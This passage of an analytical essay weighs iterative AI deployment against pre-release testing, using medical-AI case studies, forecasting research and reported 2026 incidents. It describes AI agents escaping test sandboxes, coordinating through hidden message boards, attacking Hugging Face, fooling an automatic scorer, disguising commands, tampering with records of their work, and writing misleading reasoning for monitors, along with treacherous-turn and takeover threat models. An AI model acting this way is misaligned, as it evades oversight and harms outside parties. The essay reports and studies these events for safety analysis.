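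OpenAI presents the episode as a lesson in the value of iterative deployment, but the unauthorised publication happened during an internal evaluation, when the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. A long, realistic test had therefore revealed the same tendency that OpenAI says its existing tests missed. The test also affected people outside OpenAI. The company quickly withdrew the result, but others working on the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody seems to have been harmed, unlike in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which also began in a test of OpenAI's agents.

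### Two medical systems

Like chatbots, a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease surprised its makers in use. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't detected early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. This could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's system could identify the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

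Researchers had already tested such an algorithm on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge. The test could show how well the algorithm read usable photographs, but not how many of them a busy clinic would produce.

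In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics during regular visits over eight months. The visits accompanied a study of the system's accuracy, in which patients had agreed to take part under medical supervision. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If an image was rejected, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had let them screen only ten patients in two hours.

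The researchers changed the procedure while the study was still running. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so patients no longer automatically had to travel. Google's team also began working with local medical staff to design new routines for the clinics. The fieldwork also revealed a benefit that an accuracy test would have missed. Several nurses hoped to use the system's results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said in the extracts from Beede and colleagues.

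*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, reported that the system was about as accurate as retina specialists. It was right 79% of the time when it flagged a patient, compared with 76% for the specialists, and 95.5% of the time when it cleared one, compared with 92.4%. The original forecast of accuracy was therefore reasonable, but Google was wrong to expect that accuracy alone would make the system useful in a clinic. Beede concluded that developers must understand how such tools work in context "before they're widely deployed". That supports gradual release, but not early release to large numbers of people.

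Epic Systems took longer to correct a more serious error. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use its record-keeping software, and in 2018 it released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic had built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The usual measure for such models is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

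Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Warnings would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but the model identified only 183 of these patients.

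The two sets of figures differ partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently, with Epic identifying cases from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so some of its warnings may have repeated what doctors already suspected. Results varied a lot between hospitals, and outside checks of the model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

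Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in November 2022, about four years after the original. Developers had trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital could adjust it to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems.

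| Measure | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis, with the model set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and this time Epic's estimate, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outsiders found. But even at the best site, 74% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The comparison also left out the 10% to 30% of cases in which patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before they had a blood count.

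Epic repaired the product, but many of its customers kept using the original model. Over 100 organisations still had it in August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study. Widespread use did not reveal the problem by itself, because doctors can see false alarms but not alarms that should have sounded and didn't. Researchers had to compare the scores with patients' records, and a hospital could do that before any doctor received an alert. At all four health systems in the later study, the original model kept calculating scores in the background after its replacement took over, without alerting anyone.

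### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

People usually write case histories because something went wrong, so a collection of them cannot show how often tests fail. Forecasting a fixed list of faults before each release and then checking every forecast is more informative. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and applied the same method retrospectively to earlier models in the GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

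One of OpenAI's standard tests gives a new model requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The standard test had correctly predicted the direction of change in seven, about as many as guessing would. Their simulation, which has the new model answer a random sample of real conversations, was right in 12. Although there were only 13 cases, the gap is large.

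OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs ten times in 100,000 messages, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about seven. The method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. The researchers work for OpenAI. They finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

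The comparison supports the third premise better than OpenAI's own case histories do, because it shows that a demanding test can be a poor guide to ordinary use. But it also weakens the case for learning from each new release, since data from the previous release supplied much of the missing information. The researchers know of only one new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during those months, the use of the browser as a calculator, which began with GPT-5.1. They found afterwards that their method would have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common fault.

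Behaviour in use is also hard to measure. The rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release, and people ask for different things at different times of year. A developer who compares a test with a single week of use may therefore be misled. The figures exclude business customers and conversations with attached files, where faults may be more or less common.

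Simulation is hardest for agents, because their actions can change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues did not want an unreleased model acting on live systems, so they had a second model imitate the responses its commands would have received. At first, another model shown a real record and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model was given the original record, the code as it stood at the time, and examples of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They used this method to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories when OpenAI's staff used it for programming.

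Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. Outsiders would still be well behind the developer, because the WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

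Williams and colleagues want developers to treat safety tests as forecasts and publish "post-release scorecards". If companies did this for every release, readers could judge how well calibrated the forecasts were without relying on the cases a company chooses to describe.

### Could the developers have found out sooner?

| Case | Who gives the account | Time from first use to correction | Check that might have exposed the error sooner |
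|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The developer | Up to 21 months | None obvious |
| ChatGPT | Journalists, mostly from interviews with staff | Five days | None obvious |
| GPT-4o | The developer | Five days | A test for sycophancy |
| Long-running model | The developer | Not published | Longer and more realistic tests |
| Eye screening | The developer's researchers | Within eight months | A test that included poor photographs from clinics |
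| Sepsis | Outside researchers | About four years | Running the model without alerts at each hospital |

A defender of early deployment can fairly object that the last column relies on hindsight for the long-running model, whose persistence was new. Once people know about an error, they can always describe a test that would have caught it. The objection is weaker for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as something to avoid. It is also weaker for the medical systems. Google's designers had chosen to make their system reject poor images, and anyone could have counted how many such images clinics produced.

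Nobody in these cases compared releasing the system with holding it back for more testing. Nobody knows whether another month of work on the GPT-4o update would have exposed the flattery. Similarly, the first Michigan study measured how well the sepsis model predicted, but it had no group of patients treated without the model, so it could not show whether the alerts helped or harmed patients.

The developers' accounts also deserve some scepticism. OpenAI releases its systems in steps and has an interest in showing that this works. It could hardly have hidden GPT-4o's behaviour, which millions of people could see, but outsiders would probably have heard much less about the long-running model if the company had not described it. The Thai study is more credible because Google's own staff published results that made its product look worse. The sepsis studies are the strongest evidence of the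 six because outsiders checked a developer's claim against patients' records and published the figures.

All six cases led to changes, and in most of them the developer also revised a belief about misuse, demand, personal advice, supervision or nurses' working days in Thailand. None of the accounts describes anyone revising a forecast of how fast AI would improve.

The cases also leave out every failure that nobody noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one way to look for these. AI models search real ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then judge whether the chatbot did something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules. In one, the chatbot repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited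 for hours. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults.

Newer models were better at this search than older ones, so developers may now find faults they would have missed a year or two ago. But the method depends on users becoming unhappy. Users who enjoy being flattered show no unhappiness, so it could have missed much of what was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

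## When deployment corrects an error too late or not at all

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days, while Epic took about four years to replace its sepsis model. People may have suffered in the meantime, but both developers could still correct the error when they learned of it. The fourth premise of the argument for early deployment is that developers can generally do so. Critics think this premise is false for the errors that matter most.

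### The cost of a delay

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses happens about 100 times a day in a system used ten million times a day. If the developer needs two days to find and correct the fault, about 200 failures happen first. That is tolerable if the failure is a rude answer, but even one catastrophe is too many, and the first would come on average 14 minutes after release.

Catastrophic failures would probably be much rarer than that. The table keeps the ten million uses a day and changes only the failure rate.

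| How often the failure occurs | Average number in a two-day delay | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 uses | 200 | 14 minutes |
| Once in 10 million uses | 2 | 1 day |
| Once in a billion uses | 0.02 | 100 days |

Halving the time it takes to correct an ordinary fault halves the harm, but quick correction hardly helps with a catastrophe, because the first failure does the damage. A period without failures is also poor evidence that a system is safe. If a system fails on average once in a billion uses and is used about 10 million times a day, its developer has an even chance of seeing no failures for 69 days.

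Suppose people will accept at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year of use at this volume. The failure rate then has to be below about one in 360 billion uses. Showing this with 95% confidence by counting failures alone would require more than a trillion uses without one, which would take about 300 years. A developer therefore needs some other reason for confidence, such as an understanding of how the system works or a barrier that limits the damage when it fails.

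### A single critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get AI's goals right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand. But an error on the critical try would leave no one alive to correct it, so developers would have to learn everything they need from systems that are not yet that dangerous.

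In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that lessons from early deployment could mislead. He described a system whose goals conflict with people's and which is clever enough to understand its position. It would cooperate while people could still switch it off, and act against them only once it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". While the system was weak, people would see the same good behaviour that they would see from a safe one.

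A clean record is stronger evidence that a system is honest if a deceptive system would slip often. Suppose people initially put the chance that a system is deceptive at 10%, and would notice any slip. If a deceptive system slips once in 100,000 uses, a million clean uses reduce that chance to about one in 200,000. If it slips once in a billion uses, the same record leaves the chance at almost exactly 10%.

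Defenders of early deployment can reply that progress has mostly been gradual, so a system will probably attempt deception before it can deceive well, and people will probably catch the clumsy attempts. They can also argue that even if developers held back today's systems, someone might still eventually run the first dangerous one, and a developer who has watched weaker systems fail is better prepared for it.

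That reply is sound only if developers find out why the clumsy attempts happened. If they just train the system until they see no more attempts, they may only have reduced the rate from once in 100,000 uses to once in a billion.

### Misleading signals and missing ones

Researchers have found that some models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

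Real use should reveal what a model does when it does not detect a test. This is a fair argument for deployment when the faults are common ones, such as invented facts, but a poor one for dangerous behaviour, because people would first see that behaviour where it could do real damage. OpenAI's simulations are meant to avoid this, but they cannot reproduce situations that no earlier user created.

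Some harms give no clear signal. Suppose 1% of people become seriously depressed in a given year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises the figure to 1.1%. Among ten million heavy users, that means 10,000 cases on top of the 100,000 that would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones the chatbot caused. Researchers would have to follow about 160,000 heavy users and as many comparable non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

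Stepwise release can help because a developer can give a new version to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting. This comparison is no longer possible once everyone has the new version. It also detects only harms to users that appear before the next group gets access. If companies that use AI hire fewer trainees, for example, the applicants who lose out may never have used the system. And if a harm takes three years to develop while developers replace their models every few months, the model that caused it will be out of service long before anyone notices.

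### Collingridge's dilemma

Lead in petrol did slow, diffuse harm of this kind. Manufacturers began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. By the time governments acted on the evidence that it damaged health, refineries and cars depended on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

David Collingridge discussed lead in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which set out the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. Early deployment is meant to reveal the effects sooner, but it can also establish the technology sooner and so make it harder to change.

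Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options that they could easily correct later, because he thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. Iterative deployment fits this advice well as long as each step can be reversed. OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Many of Epic's customers also kept the original sepsis model long after a better one was available.

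The dilemma therefore applies to an AI system when people come to depend on it faster than they learn about it. Collingridge's period of cheap and easy change may have lasted decades for petrol but only weeks for chatbots, given how fast ChatGPT spread.

### Lessons that do not carry over

A developer's lessons from one system may not hold for the next. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but that poorly predicted the behavior of the long-running model its staff used in 2026. A researcher told Mills that many current safety methods will "go out the window" once models are smarter than people and can trick them.

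Lessons from earlier models can still be useful even if they carry over imperfectly. OpenAI's simulations relied on conversations with earlier models, and their typical forecast was fairly close, so common faults evidently change slowly enough for experience with those models to help. Experience helps least when a model gains a new ability. A cautious developer could treat the first model with such an ability as though it had no safety record, and release it to very few people. A company racing its competitors may not want that delay.

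### Who benefits from carrying on?

Releasing a strong model also puts pressure on competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If each release makes rivals hurry, everyone has less time to learn from it.

The company that interprets feedback from deployment also earns money by continuing to deploy. With GPT-4o, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' unease. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can worsen AI's risks. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

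Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and he gives no figures, but a successful company plausibly has more influence on its rivals than a small one that refuses to compete.

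He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), finds no explanation of why the company would notice this and then act on it. Having someone else interpret the evidence would be safer. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but not given them everything the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

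### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

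METR and Redwood Research found in an outside investigation that the agents did not need to steal the answers to their tasks, because they had already found a general way to cheat. They also found that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes these findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

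The attack poses a problem for both sides of the argument about deployment. It happened in a test before any release, so a developer could discover the behaviour without real customers. But the main advantage of testing is keeping outsiders safe, and this test harmed another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI already had these safeguards but ran the test without them.

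Feedback came quickly, though not from OpenAI's own monitoring. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI contacted the company without knowing that the agents were its own. On 19 July OpenAI identified a break-in on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials the agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. It realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

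Other incidents took longer to come out. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Outside researchers found that a group of OpenAI's agents, probably a separate one, had been using a German website as a message board since May. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to know about this but had not disclosed it. California requires companies to report only "critical" incidents, and its threshold is high. A developer can learn from an incident it does not disclose, but its competitors and the government cannot.

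The attack also shows how fast experience goes out of date. Cotra studies AI misbehaviour for a living, and she lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began. She had not expected the scale of the attack, its real purpose, the message boards, the agents' willingness to spoil their own results to help the group, or their tampering with the records of their own work. In the best-known cases of cheating six months earlier, a single agent had edited a test or opened a file of answers. Someone who knew those cases could have predicted more cheating, but probably not hundreds of agents working together.

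Cotra thinks this may be the last clear warning. About 7% of the records her team examined contained commands that the agents had disguised as something else. The disguises were fairly obvious and were meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. Agents that tried to fool people might leave much less evidence. She expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she thinks it could plausibly grow into a takeover.

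This is one investigator's judgement, and she offers no calculation for it. Her forecast has a deadline, around the end of February 2027, but it will be hard to check because a successful operation would by definition be hidden. The July evidence supports the reply to Bostrom, at least for now, because agents capable of large-scale deception were still doing it badly enough for people to catch them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September over the risks, drew some hope from the attack. He wrote that such warnings had made agreements between American companies to slow down "more viable".

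A developer has to know what caused an error to stop it from happening again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the agents' behaviour and whether the planned remedies would deal with that, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. The July inquiry was much narrower. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, who wrote a 91-page report, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No outsider investigated the break-in on OpenAI's own systems, which some researchers consider more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. A later model may look for another route if OpenAI closed the one these agents used without finding out why they were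 looking.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic had already decided in the spring not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair flaws before others gained similar tools. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* welcomes the decision but calls the arrangement a cartel, and notes that holding the model back also makes it harder for rivals to copy.

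Anthropic's limited first release of Mythos had a purpose beyond feedback. The early users were supposed to repair software so that a later release would do less harm. Anthropic acted on a forecast of misuse instead of waiting for it to happen. In Wildavsky's terms, it chose anticipation over resilience, but the limited release was also a way to build resilience. The company then moved to wider releases, and by November it was selling Mythos 5.2.

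OpenAI stopped at an earlier stage. In September it paused the training and testing of most of its strongest models after one of them got past security measures and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reports. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

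By late November some staff doubted that caution about timing would be enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep such models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Nobody has polled the staff, so "many" could be a small share of them, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the events of July had already shown.

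These decisions could show iterative deployment either working or reaching its limit. A halt before release can be a success for the method, because a developer that releases in steps has to be willing not to take the next one. On that reading, the case of GPT-6.1 Astra went as it should. But the warnings in these cases came from tests, from staff and from a forecast of what criminals would do with a model, and none came from a general release. The cases therefore support careful work before release much more strongly than they support releasing early.

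Under the proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies, early deployment would no longer work as a way to correct errors, because companies would learn about these models only from their own employees and perhaps a few customers. Everyone else would lose the chance to adapt gradually, the second benefit OpenAI had expected from early release, while companies could still use the models to build stronger ones.

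### The limits proposed on 30 November

On 30 November, both companies announced plans to apply controls before release. Amodei said Anthropic would begin the main training of its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. After it trains a model more advanced than any before, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

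Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. If so, Anthropic was again acting on a forecast, although it had good reason to make one after the incidents at several companies that summer.

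In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit.

OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that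 ignored it. Amodei would settle these matters by law and let the government block training as well as release.

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, observes that nobody outside the company saw the training run's original start date or will see the run begin. The company had told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares went on sale. It also released new versions of its main products in September and November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays "costly", yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise does not show that investors liked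 the delay, though it does suggest that they did not think it would cost much.

The time these measures would gain is uncertain. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives estimates from the group's model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
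|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figures in the table are the middle of a very wide range, and the estimates are themselves forecasts about the pace of AI, with the same weaknesses as other such forecasts.

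Even so, they can be compared with the time people have needed to learn from real incidents. Fourteen days would have been enough for OpenAI to discover in July that the agents were its own. It would probably not be enough for the full investigation METR has in mind, but 60 to 90 days might be. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

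## Whether forecasters revise their views after being wrong

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts to put probabilities on future events, and he later checked their answers. Events the experts considered 90% certain happened about 70% of the time, he said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. The experts had ready explanations for their failures.

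Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, summarises the excuses experts gave when their forecasts failed. Many said that the event had nearly happened. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. Some "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for experts who explain most things with one big idea, said Tetlock had not waited long enough for the trends they saw to take effect. Almost nobody made the same allowances for other people whose predictions failed. Tetlock adjusted the scores for these excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse than experts who drew on many ideas. By the end, forecasters who had started out thinking they were good at forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about its value.

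"Nearly right" and "right but early" are sometimes fair defences. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 90% chance of happening by a certain date, while a rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence in her theory should fall from 80% to 36%. But suppose her theory also gives an 80% chance of a near miss if the event doesn't happen, while the rival theory gives 20%. After a near miss, her confidence should fall only to 70%. She needs to decide what counts as a near miss before she knows the outcome, because otherwise she can stay at 80% whatever happens.

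Tetlock's experts had little chance to learn, however, because they had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt, clear feedback. Their excuses show how people defend old forecasts, but better feedback might still have made a difference.

### What weather forecasters learn from daily feedback

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have published rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, and they soon find out whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably.

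An earlier experiment shows that weather forecasters were skilled, but only narrowly. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters in St Louis over one winter, each for a 12-hour period ending at most 36 hours ahead. On their usual task, estimating the chance of rain at a typical point in the area, their average forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency of 22.7%.

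The forecasters also estimated the chance of rain anywhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 gauges, and were much worse at this. Their average estimate was 24%, but it rained somewhere in the area in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, the forecaster gave rain somewhere in the area a lower probability than rain at one particular gauge inside it, which is logically inconsistent.

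The Weather Service normally checked its forecasts against a single official gauge, so the forecasters had received years of feedback on the usual question and probably none on the other, although both concerned the same rain. If calibration did not carry over between such similar questions, a developer who becomes good at predicting a chatbot's faults may not get any better at predicting unemployment.

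Forecasters can remain biased even when they get feedback every day. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 14 months of the channel's forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its forecasts below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. This may be because viewers complain more about unexpected rain than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, which would give the channel little reason to correct the bias.

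### The Good Judgment Project

Political forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts, but Tetlock later helped lead a project that scored them on a large scale. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The agency chose questions with clear answers, most of which would be known within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that the agency stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

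*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. When they were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time, a far smaller gap than Tetlock had found among his experts.

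The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in an online team of about 15, and randomly chose some of them to receive an hour of training. Trainees learned to ask how often similar things had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for overconfidence. A quiz in the training showed them how accurate their confidence was.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence, in percentage points |
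|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the other two columns because of rounding.)

Training mainly made forecasters less confident, and teamwork mainly made them more accurate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that identifying the top 2% of forecasters and having them work together also helped.

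These results are encouraging, but they don't clearly show that forecasters learn from their mistakes. People took the training before they made any forecasts, so it reduced overconfidence without anyone first being proved wrong. All the volunteers saw their scores, so the study could not compare them with a group that got no feedback. Calibration improved during each tournament year, but people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one.

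The volunteers were also unusual. Most spent several hours a week forecasting for at most $250 a year, plus a $100 bonus for returning. Few had built a career on a particular answer, unlike a researcher who has spent decades on one approach to AI. Even so, they were absolutely sure in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts came true only 84% of the time.

### Caution after 1973

AI researchers learned from a public failure of their own. Muehlhauser found general agreement among historians that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. Daniel Crevier, one of those historians, wrote that researchers seemed to have learned "to guard against exaggerating". During the 1970s the field also moved from general problem-solving systems to programs for narrow, expert tasks.

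Many researchers also seem to have stopped publishing forecasts, which would explain why the search that Muehlhauser examined found only three from 1971 to 1992. He knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005. The lack of published forecasts spared the field further embarrassment, but it also meant that nobody could check whether researchers' private expectations had become more accurate.

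The evidence that this caution caused the underestimates of the 2020s is poor. Muehlhauser's study, finished in 2016, did not examine the question. The researchers surveyed that year were too early about as often as they were too late, which would be odd if they had inherited a general habit of caution. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI even more than the experts did, although most had no career in AI and so no past embarrassment to avoid repeating. Caution may have made some older researchers' forecasts too conservative, but something else must explain why outsiders made the same mistake. A likelier cause is that forecasters expected a slow trend to stay slow, which can mislead even people who know nothing of the field's history.

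### Dates that moved

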